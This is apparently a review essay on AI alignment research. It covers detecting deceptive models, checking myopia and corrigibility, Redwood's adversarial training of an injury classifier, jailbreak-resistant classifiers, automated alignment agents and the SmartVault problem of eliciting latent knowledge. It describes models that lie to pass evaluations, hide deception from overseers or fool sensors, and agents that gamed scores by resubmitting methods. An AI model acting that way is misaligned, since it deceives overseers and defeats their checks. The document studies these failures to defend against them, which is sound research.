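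The critic accepted that watching the whole of training would make things much safer, but thought Hubinger was too pessimistic about finished models, except when the model is much smarter than the overseer. Shah agreed with Hubinger's main point, that tools that prevent deception from developing can be weaker than tools that detect it in any model, provided that deception appears gradually. He also asked what data anyone would train the direct detector on, and why it would generalize from those examples to real models. The critic had already conceded the related weakness that nobody can train a human overseer this way.

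Some later work does aim at models that are already deceptive. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from FAR.AI, considers a model that becomes deceptive, passes its evaluations by lying, and then causes harm in deployment. The article proposes reading the model's internals during evaluation to detect the lies. Developers might, for example, ask the model whether it answered as the user would want if fully informed, supply the answer "yes" themselves, and check whether that answer registers internally as a lie. Whether this is practical remains an open question. The article claims that lie detection could catch many instances of deception and would be valuable even if it missed some. A worst-case target requires more than catching many instances, so the article gives a reason to inspect finished models but doesn't show that inspection can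 establish that a model isn't deceptive.

Another commenter identified a weakness in Hubinger's alternative. If developers train a model against a test of acceptability, they may teach it to pass the test while making its bad behaviour harder to see. Hubinger called this one of the main concerns, but replied that the test has to work only until the model would become deceptive. Before that point, he argued, developers face ordinary overfitting, in which a model exploits the flaws of a measure without trying to trick the developers, and he thought that problem solvable. His reply assumes that developers start early enough and can test for something that disappears before deception begins. He proposed testing for myopia, roughly a lack of concern for anything beyond the immediate task, because a model has to start caring about the longer term before it has any reason to deceive.

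## Choosing a property to check

Even a test for deception that no model could fool would show only that a model isn't deceptive yet. Also, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave in some specified way. Some researchers therefore looked instead for a property that an overseer can confirm more easily and that a deceptive model cannot have.

Hubinger explored this idea in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019). He added two requirements to Christiano's conditions for acceptability: an amplified overseer must be able to verify the property without great difficulty, and training must be able to find a model that has it. He also wanted the property to describe how the model works internally, because an overseer can confirm a purely behavioural property only by trying every input, which nobody can do.

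### Myopia

A myopic model considers only how best to answer the current question. Suppose a firm asks a model to record an invoice. A myopic model writes the entry that best matches what a careful bookkeeper would write. A model that plans ahead might write the same entry because a history of good work will eventually get it access to the bank account. This kind of deception means cooperating now for a later benefit, so a model that places no value on later outcomes has no reason to do it.

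*Open Problems with Myopia* reduces this to a game with one button. An agent that presses it gains 1 point in the current round and loses 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model does in training. The goal is an agent that reliably presses the button.

Hubinger suggested that an overseer could look for myopia as a barrier in the model's planning. The model may know that its answer will affect next week, but it never uses that effect when searching for a good answer. He argued that such barriers may be quite common. An agent that cares about the world already has one, because it changes its beliefs to fit the world without changing the world to fit its beliefs.

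The barrier also has to apply to whatever the model creates, because a myopic model might search for a good strategy and find one that isn't myopic. Hubinger called this problem "forwarding the guarantee" and suggested having the overseer check that every search inside the model imposes the same barrier on its results.

### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the other main candidate. If the firm decides to change how its model flags suspicious invoices, a corrigible model lets it do so and points out any flaw in the new rule that the staff have missed. Christiano proposed act-based corrigibility, in which a model respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. People usually want such a model to become more corrigible, so a model that starts out roughly corrigible should help them correct its remaining flaws. Christiano described this as a broad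 basin, meaning that models can start from many different points and still become corrigible.

Hubinger wanted this property to be something an overseer could find inside a model, so he imagined a model that has an estimate of what people want but gives more weight to their own view. Such a model would accept corrections to its starting assumptions.

Wei Dai asked what "short-term preferences" are, how a model could learn them separately from long-term ones, and why satisfying them would be enough. People may not recognise which resources matter to their long-term goals, and they may lose control without noticing, for example when an argument changes their mind. Hubinger answered that no existing definition of act-based corrigibility satisfied him, although he thought there was something real to define. This gap is serious because the property was meant to replace the undefined word "unacceptable"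 with something an overseer can check.

### Safe, acceptable, and believed acceptable

A research agenda for acceptability verification, written mostly around 2020, states what any such property would have to do. It uses three predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a model M:

- S(M): the model is safe, in the weak sense that it avoids the catastrophe in question, such as deception;
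- A(M): the model is acceptable, meaning that it really has the chosen property, such as myopia;
- O_A(M): the overseer believes that the model is acceptable.

The agenda then imposes two basic conditions on every model M.

**Basic acceptability:** A(M) → S(M). If a model is acceptable, it is safe.

**Basic oversight:** S(M) ∧ O_A(M) → A(M). If a model is safe and the overseer believes it is acceptable, it is acceptable.

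Three yes-or-no predicates allow eight kinds of model, and the conditions exclude three of them.

| Safe | Acceptable | Overseer approves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The kind of model developers want |
| Yes | Yes | No | Harmless, but the overseer wrongly rejects it |
| Yes | No | No | Harmless, but lacks the property |
| Yes | No | Yes | Excluded by basic oversight |
| No | Yes | Yes | Excluded by basic acceptability |
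| No | Yes | No | Excluded by basic acceptability |
| No | No | No | Catastrophic, and the overseer rejects it |
| No | No | Yes | Catastrophic, and the overseer approves it |

A bookkeeping model could be myopic, and its overseer could correctly recognise that it is, yet the model could still be deceptive. In symbols, this is ¬S(M) ∧ A(M) ∧ O_A(M). Better transparency tools wouldn't help, because the overseer is right about the model and the developers chose the wrong property to check. Basic oversight doesn't apply to this model, because that condition covers only safe models. Basic acceptability excludes it, but someone still has to show that myopia meets that condition, which means showing that no myopic model can be deceptive.

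Neither condition excludes the deceptive model in the last row of the table, which lacks the property and fools the overseer. This is deliberate, because a condition that no model could ever fool the overseer would be too strong to satisfy. The agenda's goal is instead to ensure that training never reaches a catastrophic model, whether or not that model would fool the overseer.

This requires three more conditions. First, training must start from a safe model. Second, it must be impossible for a single update to turn the kind of model developers want into a catastrophic one, so that training always passes first through a buffer of harmless models that the overseer rejects. Third, every update within the buffer must move the model away from danger. In the bookkeeping case, the model would first begin to give weight to what happens next week, the overseer would notice, and training would remove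 the tendency before the model had produced any plan to deceive.

The agenda gives several reasons not to wait until the overseer sees deception before correcting it, and two of them concern what happens as training continues. Early in training, a model may deceive so clumsily that the overseer catches it every time, but a more capable model may hide its deception as soon as it starts deceiving. And if developers train a deceptive model to look acceptable to the overseer, the easiest improvement may be to deceive better. In either case, the overseer no longer sees any deception, which from outside looks just like a successful repair.

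This makes the overseer's job easier, because the overseer only needs to be right about models that aren't yet trying to mislead anyone. But developers need to know a lot about how the model changes during training. A small change in a model's parameters can greatly change its behavior, and very large models may need few updates to learn something new. Ensuring that the starting model is safe is also not trivial if developers begin with a pretrained language model. Finally, a wide buffer rules out many harmless models, some of which may be the most useful.

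### What the property adds to a whole scheme

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared complete plans on four questions: whether the training objective is a good one, whether training produces a model that pursues it, whether developers can afford the training, and whether the result is useful enough. A property such as myopia helps mainly with the second question, and Hubinger's answer to that question mentions myopia for nine of the eleven proposals.

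In one proposal, developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult the model. Each time the target of imitation changes, the human inspects the current model with help from an earlier version. Hubinger thought that these inspections might come too late to find deception directly, and proposed using them to verify myopia instead. In another proposal, developers make the inspection part of the training score, as in relaxed adversarial training. This could steer the model away from deception throughout training, unless the model just learns to pass the inspection.

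Myopia fits these plans because the standard for each answer is fixed, namely how close it is to what the assisted human would have said. It fits less well where the reward depends on what happens later. For plans that train a model to maximise a learned reward, Hubinger suggested checking that the model's objective covers nothing beyond the current episode (a whole run of steps), but he expected this property to be less natural and harder to verify. In debate, one debater would fail a check for plain honesty because it has to argue for a position it doesn't believe.

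Myopia was meant to serve one purpose in a larger plan. A myopic model can still have a bad objective or be useless, and the other parts of the plan have to address those problems.

### Can a myopic model still deceive?

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways basic acceptability could fail. In one, the agents in successive rounds of the button game reason alike and know it. An agent that presses can infer that its predecessor also pressed, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9 points, while an agent that refrains can infer that its predecessor refrained, leaving it with 0. An agent that cares only about its own round may therefore choose not to press. A model in training might behave well on similar grounds, reasoning that it exists only because earlier versions of it behaved well.

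Uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after round 1,000, and an agent doesn't know which round it is in. It gains 1 point by pressing, but its expected loss is 10 points times the probability that it is past round 1,000, so it won't press if that probability exceeds 10%. A myopic model that doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment might deceive for the same reason.

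A more basic problem is that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Not pressing the button, for example, fits the goal "do not press the button". A model could have the myopic goal of doing well in training for its own sake, so myopia alone never guarantees safety. The post describes such goals as unlikely in practice, because they are more complicated than most training objectives and training would have no easy path to them.

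For the other failures, it proposes agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. These agents would never cooperate with copies of themselves or wonder who they are. One commenter guessed that ensuring this would be about as hard as aligning the agents. Another thought that current reinforcement learning already encourages some of this behaviour, but still worried that an agent might be uncertain about where it is, and doubted that anyone could guarantee that it wouldn't modify itself.

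How long the "present" lasts also matters. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a system with a one-second horizon would use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if this helped it in the second half. Developers would have to choose a horizon too short for such behavior, and he asked how short that is.

### What myopia costs

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who works on power-seeking, suggested a different property, in which a model pursues its objective but penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve it. He expected this to sacrifice less capability than myopia. Hubinger replied that how much capability myopia sacrifices depends on the plan. It would be a big handicap for a model that learns human values and acts on them, but it helps a model that imitates a human who can consult it. An imitator that planned ahead might output a blank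 answer to make that human easier to predict. A myopic imitator has no such incentive and gives a more useful answer.

The drawback of myopic training is harder to avoid outside imitation. One critic gave the example of an agent that sends an email. With ordinary rewards, the overseer can wait for the reply before rewarding or punishing the agent. With myopic training, the overseer has to decide now whether the email was a good idea. A defender answered that someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback. He added that small errors in rewarding outcomes can encourage a catastrophe, while small errors in approving individual actions rarely do. The critic doubted this for difficult tasks, where an overseer who approves actions by predicting their outcomes may reintroduce the same errors.

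Both were mainly thinking of an overseer more capable than the agent, as Christiano was in 2018. The critic thought the answer would depend on what happens during amplification. They agreed that training a model on immediate feedback probably doesn't make it think myopically. If so, an overseer can't tell whether a model thinks myopically from how it was trained, and has to look inside the model to find out.

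### When people mislabel corrigibility

The objection to corrigibility starts with the training data, because people have to label examples of corrigible behaviour and some of their labels will be wrong. A capable model learns to predict the labels, including the errors. Random errors might cancel out, but errors that come from misunderstanding the property are systematic, and the people who made them will also miss them when they inspect the result. Suppose the firm's staff label a model corrigible whenever it asks permission before a large payment. The model may learn to word its requests in whatever way gets them approved. Its record would look excellent to the staff, and a more capable model would be better at getting approval this way.

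The critic who made this argument conceded that it hardly applies to mathematical proofs, which people can check almost without error. It applies most where nobody understands the desired behaviour well, and he considered corrigibility an example. He concluded that testing and revising the model wouldn't help, because the testers share the labellers' misunderstanding.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple idea that people can grasp intuitively, and that developers should make it a model's only goal because a model with other goals has reasons to resist correction. He argues that even an almost corrigible model should help its developers repair it. In reply to the critic, Harms granted that nobody would get a perfectly corrigible agent on the first attempt. He hoped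 for one that stays well-behaved in laboratory-like conditions long enough for people to refine it, and he saw the main disagreement as whether such refinement can work.

His attempt to define the property mathematically gives the critic some support. Harms wanted to reward an AI for empowering a person. If a person's actions fully reveal the values behind them and the AI can bring about any outcome, his formula reduces to the average of

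v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

over two randomly chosen sets of values, v and v′. Here f gives the outcome for a person who truly holds the values listed first and whose actions express those listed second. The formula rewards outcomes that serve the values a person expresses, and subtracts a baseline. But in the baseline, true and expressed values always match. An AI can therefore raise its score by obeying whenever they differ and ruining the world whenever they match. Real people mostly act on their own values, so they would get the ruined world.

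Harms published this correction in November 2025, more than a year after the formula. None of his readers seemed to have noticed the error, though he says few had examined the math closely. The error doesn't refute the intuitive idea, and he still considers corrigibility the better target, but he became more pessimistic about refinement. A small improvement in corrigibility may require a large change to the model, and without a better theory, developers may remove every visible sign of a flaw without fixing it.

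### From a target to a check

Recent work has pursued both properties as training goals. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) present a vision of large general-purpose models whose overriding objective is to let designated people guide and correct them. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. MONA optimises each action for a human's judgement of whether it is generally good, so the human is the one who considers later consequences.

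Corrigibility as a sole target defines what developers should aim for, and MONA changes the incentives during training, but neither verifies a large model. An overseer would still need a way to confirm that the finished model has the property. Harms told Wilbin in an undated interview that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility, and that the field needed experiments.

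## The injury classifier and training against one defined failure

Nobody has defined corrigibility or myopia well enough to check a large model for either. Researchers could instead start with a failure that people can already define and recognise, and see whether training can eliminate it. In 2021, Christiano split alignment into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and described where such an experiment would fit.

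### Low stakes and high stakes

A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the model's average behaviour over a long period counts. The period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. Sorting a firm's invoices into folders is low-stakes as long as someone notices the misfiled ones, but access to the firm's bank account is not if the model can empty it with one transfer.

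Christiano also gave a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions before developers can retrain the model on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than ρk√T. If the model makes 100 times as many decisions, this limit is ten times higher, so the allowed loss per decision falls to a tenth. But the limit offers no useful protection if ρk, roughly the damage a model can do before anyone retrains it, is as large as the value of everything the developers care about.

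In a low-stakes situation, retraining can repair the harm from unfamiliar inputs, so the main remaining task is to give the model good feedback. Christiano warned that bad feedback could still be dangerous, because things can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. He also admitted that the mathematical guarantee behind his argument holds for simpler kinds of optimisation, but that nobody can prove it for neural networks.

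The high-stakes part is avoiding rare decisions that retraining cannot undo. Christiano worked mainly on the low-stakes part, partly because he could define it but didn't yet know how to formulate catastrophes. For the high-stakes part, he proposed an experiment to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose board he sat on.

### A stand-in for catastrophe

In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) described Redwood's attempt to build a system that continues stories without ever injuring a character. Redwood wanted a task where mistakes do no harm, so that it could practise for a problem developers may one day face. They may have a powerful system that must never behave in a certain way, such as deceiving them, and a slow procedure for recognising that behaviour, such as a careful human or an amplified overseer. They would then need a fast filter that copies the slow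 procedure and errs on the side of caution, and eventually a model that is itself just as cautious.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They assumed that an overseer can safely detect a catastrophe in any new example during training, but is too expensive to consult on every output afterwards. People might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. The team chose injuries because non-experts can recognise them and fairly small models can handle the task.

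In the system, a language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury. If the score is too high, the first model tries again, up to 100 times, and the system outputs nothing if every attempt fails. A "catastrophe" is a sentence that introduces an injury and that the classifier lets through.

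### What counts as an injury

Labellers had instructions to use the most natural reading of the text. A sentence counted if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. A separate document covered edge cases, many of them from fan fiction. Shlegeris reports that damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, so labellers had to ask whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator did.

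More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team treated "unsure" as an injury when training the classifier. For the test data, two people labelled each snippet and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary snippets but on 10.2% of the snippets that adversaries had written. The written definition therefore worked almost perfectly on ordinary stories but much less well on the adversaries' snippets, which matter most for a worst-case target. This is to be expected, because an adversary trying to get an injury past the classifier will often write a sentence that people also find ambiguous.

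Shlegeris also found a question that the definition didn't settle. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character, and the continuation reports only that a few "were successful". Some of the classifiers failed to flag this. He suspected that they hadn't understood what the priests had succeeded at, because smaller language models continued the story as if nothing bad had happened, while the largest version of GPT-3 did not. At that stage, he didn't count such cases as failures, since he was interested in systems that do something bad intentionally. He was applying Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, which required finding out what a model had understood. The published paper avoids the problem by counting every missed injury as a failure.

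### Three kinds of adversary

The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new one after each.

In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and could submit one only if the classifier scored it below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which added 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they lowered it. This added 4,904 examples. The highlighting used the classifier's gradients, so it gave contractors a little of the access to internals that Christiano had hoped would make the search easier.

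The team trained each new classifier on the examples from every round so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so that all four classifiers trained on 166,210 snippets and differed only in the kind of data.

The team also tried to train a language model to write attacks, without much success. The team had no automatic way to tell a missed injury from a harmless sentence. Shlegeris had noticed a more general obstacle: developers can use any method for predicting the classifier's mistakes to correct them in deployment. Once they do, they need another source of knowledge to find the remaining mistakes. That knowledge would come from an amplified overseer in Hubinger's scheme, but in this project it came from people reading short stories.

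### A cautious filter

The team looked for the strictest threshold that would not make the stories noticeably worse. It asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a 50% preference for the filtered ones would mean no loss of quality. When the final classifier rejected every sentence it scored above 0.18%, people still preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this mattered little because the generator could try again.

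This supports one half of Christiano's original hope, that a model can stay well clear of catastrophe without becoming much worse at its task. The test was easy, though, because only 2.4% of the ordinary test snippets contained an injury. Shlegeris had remarked that on such data the filter mostly has to match the unfiltered model on prompts where this is extremely easy. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of their reliability to the strict thresholds and say that this approach still needs testing on open-ended tasks in general.

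The team had to correct for a bias when estimating how often the whole system fails. Suppose the classifier rejects 49 of every 50 continuations of some fight scene. Few accepted snippets in the test data will come from that scene, but in real use the generator keeps producing continuations until the classifier accepts one. The team therefore weighted each accepted snippet by w = 1/p, where p is the share of its prompt's continuations that the classifier accepts, so each accepted snippet from this scene counts 50 times. If c is 1 for an injurious snippet and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated failure rate is Σwc/Σw.

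| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% |

The final system fails about once in 45,000 outputs, which is impressive for a small model. But there is no evidence that adversarial training made failures on ordinary stories rarer. Across 100,033 test snippets, each labelled at least twice, the best and worst classifiers differed by a single missed injury, and the intervals for their failure rates overlap almost entirely. Christiano had talked of aiming for ten to thirty nines of reliability, and this system has between four and five. Ten nines would mean one failure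 in ten billion outputs, which nobody can confirm by labelling random samples.

### The time it takes to find a failure

Because random sampling reveals so little, the team also measured how long contractors needed to find an injury that the classifier missed. Without the rewriting tool, contractors took 20 minutes on average against the original classifier and 44 minutes against the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes, respectively.

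So adversarial training roughly doubled the effort needed for an attack. This took about 19,000 adversarial examples, and 26 minutes is still a short time for a determined attacker. The successful attacks seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten against each classifier, without knowing which classifier they had fooled, and found those against the later classifiers less egregious. But when members of the team attacked the classifiers using different tactics, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

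### Redwood's second account

Redwood also described the results in a blog post in May 2022. In September, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the post's tone had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, but failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training hadn't made them rarer. Some failures were flagrant. In one, which took about 40 minutes to construct, the classifier assigned a 0.10% chance of injury to a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly.

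Ziegler gives several reasons. The model was too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of one set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked most of them as injurious. The contractors also produced mainly borderline cases, because the team asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and gave them no incentive to make the injuries severe. Unsurprisingly, training on these ambiguous injuries didn't eliminate obvious ones.

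The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep repeating tactics that worked. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from learning to recognise the style of these attacks, and that the classifier might be no better at recognising injuries elsewhere. This would explain why attacking the classifier became harder while its failure rate on ordinary stories stayed the same. He expected the same problem with much more powerful models whenever the attacks are too weak to fool them.

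His last reason is that a classifier can miss an injury simply because it misunderstands a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. By contrast, the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers, such as hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false information, take skill to cause, and a model can avoid them by not attempting them. Ziegler suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself, so that a model could fail only if it understood what it was writing.

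He didn't call the project a negative result either, since better choices might have produced a better outcome. He concluded only that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness in challenging settings. The team planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer can check, and Redwood later turned to methods that don't depend on the model being aligned.

### The difficulties the experiment removed

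Most of the difficulties critics expected did not arise in this experiment. Redwood wrote down what counted as unacceptable, and its labellers could read an entire input and output in under a minute. Every input could be produced, so nobody needed pseudo-inputs. The classifier had no plan to wait for a particular moment to misbehave, so nobody had a reason to search its internals for such a plan.

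That makes the result more discouraging, because even with a written definition, competent judges and an honest model, the search for bad inputs didn't come close to reducing failures to "never". Finding rare failures was hard by itself, so the remaining difficulty isn't the old transparency problem renamed. The result is also less informative, because the experiment provides no evidence about an overseer who can't judge the output, or about a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. Christiano acknowledged at the time that the classifier's failures were honest mistakes, and guessed that this made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundredth as useful.

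The experiment tested the definition of injury to some extent, and the difficulty that remains in defining it looks smaller. People disagreed about borderline cases but not about clear ones, such as exploding eyes. Developers can treat ambiguous cases as failures, as Redwood did, provided that the extra caution has few drawbacks.

### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Since then, developers have applied the same basic design to commercial systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "constitution" defines failure by listing permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates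 training examples from the list, so developers can respond to a new danger by editing the list. One classifier checks what the user asks, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues set a weaker target than "never give a harmful answer". They want to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They argue that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps, so one leaked answer matters much less. This resembles Hubinger's calculation that the risk of a disaster falls steeply with each extra failure it requires. But his calculation assumed that failures are independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it makes them happen together.

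Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, none got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the filters. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

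Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute the filters needed and had them evaluate each answer together with the question that prompted it. In their final system, a very simple classifier called a linear probe reads the protected model's internal activations during every conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

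People spent about 1,700 hours attacking this system and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in substantial detail. At the rate measured for the previous generation, the same number of attempts would have uncovered about four such weaknesses, so finding only one is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version where the programme's own participants had found none. As with Redwood's contractors, a failed search is evidence only about what those people could find with the tools they had.

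The probe is also a small practical success for transparency. The external classifiers' mistakes overlapped more with each other's than with the probe's, so adding the probe made the filter more accurate. But developers trained it on labelled examples to recognise one kind of content, and it doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve.

### Automated repair of known failures

Filters block a failure without changing the model that produces it. Other researchers train the model itself and have begun to automate this work. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed in August with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which also appeared under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers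 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for small open models and tested each one on three to five public benchmarks per failure. A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it significantly reduced general ability.

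The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had worked on. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

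In another test, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. A monitor caught these cases, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

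These are average-case results. If a model lies on 40% of a benchmark's questions and training closes 96% of the gap, it still lies on 1.6% of them. Redwood's story filter failed far less often and still fell well short of its goal. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### How tractable a specified failure has become

Developers have made real progress since 2022. If people can describe a failure in writing, recognise it and measure it, developers can now make it much rarer with modest downsides, and some of the work no longer needs human researchers. Neither the filters nor the automated training eliminates the failure entirely, and the evidence for the filters still depends on how hard people have tried to break them. Developers can accept occasional failures where harm requires many successes, as in weapons development,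 or where someone can repair the damage.

The larger limitation is that somebody has to know about the failure first. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Without a benchmark, an automated researcher can't tell whether its changes help. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. They also expect some failures to appear only when a model works independently for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

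In an earlier post on automated research, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Designing one for a worst-case target again requires deciding what counts as unacceptable and who can recognise it. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks because benchmarks make success measurable, and contrasted them with problems that have no such test, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. A benchmark score is also weak evidence about a model that has learned to conceal its failure, whether or not someone trained it to.

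## Eliciting latent knowledge and the overseer who cannot see enough

Redwood's labellers could judge a story because everything they needed was on the page. An auditor can't always judge a firm's accounts from its ledger, because the entries may add up even if a supplier doesn't exist. A bookkeeper who invented the supplier knows it is fake, but the auditor may never find out, even if he is much smarter than she is.

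This is the problem of informed oversight, which Christiano raised in his 2018 post. The overseer needs access to what the model knew when it chose its output, and may not get it by thinking harder about the ledger.

Christiano's idea of ascription universality sets a standard for how much the overseer has to know. Someone could reasonably ascribe beliefs to parts of the model's computation, such as "this supplier doesn't exist". An overseer meets the standard if its own beliefs are at least as well informed as any that could reasonably be ascribed to any part of the computation. Hubinger borrowed this standard for his amplified overseer, but it doesn't specify how to build an overseer that meets it.

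In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the difficulty into a training problem, which they called ELK. They asked how to train a model to report facts that it relies on but its overseers cannot observe. They published the work through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded.

The documents only partly support the idea that ELK was the next step after relaxed adversarial training. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues list informed oversight and universality among earlier writings on the obstacles to debate and amplification. According to the text, ARC chose its topic because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked. He had started from a more ominous case, in which training produces a competent agent with goals of its own. In the appendix on related work, however, Christiano and colleagues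 mainly credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had studied how to match an AI's concepts to human ones. They also discuss interpretability and sensor tampering there, but never mention adversarial training. Hubinger had wanted overseers to have access to facts a model uses but does not state, which is very nearly ELK, but the appendix gives no sign that his post influenced the work.

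### The SmartVault

The main example in Christiano and colleagues is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many locks, alarms and other devices. The owner doesn't know how to operate them in the right combinations, so she trains an AI to do it. The AI's core is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and a search procedure picks the actions whose video they would rate best.

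The design is both useful and dangerous because nobody has to understand the actions. A search for plans that end with a diamond on the screen may find one that stops the robber, or one that lets the robber leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both plans produce the same video, so people rate them the same.

Christiano and colleagues agree that it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them. An owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system is already in a bad position.

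The predictor, however, must somehow represent the picture in front of the lens, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show after the theft. ARC proposes adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject any plan for which the answer is no, even if she doesn't understand how the trick works.

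These are ordinary questions. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing, and asking about it doesn't require defining a catastrophe or deciding what the AI is really trying to do.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, and its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough that people can tell exactly what happened. People label these cases, and the developers hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something people cannot follow.

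To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables that records how each depends on others. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate how likely the values of the rest are. The two networks may have very different variables. The predictor's might describe what is at every point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country".

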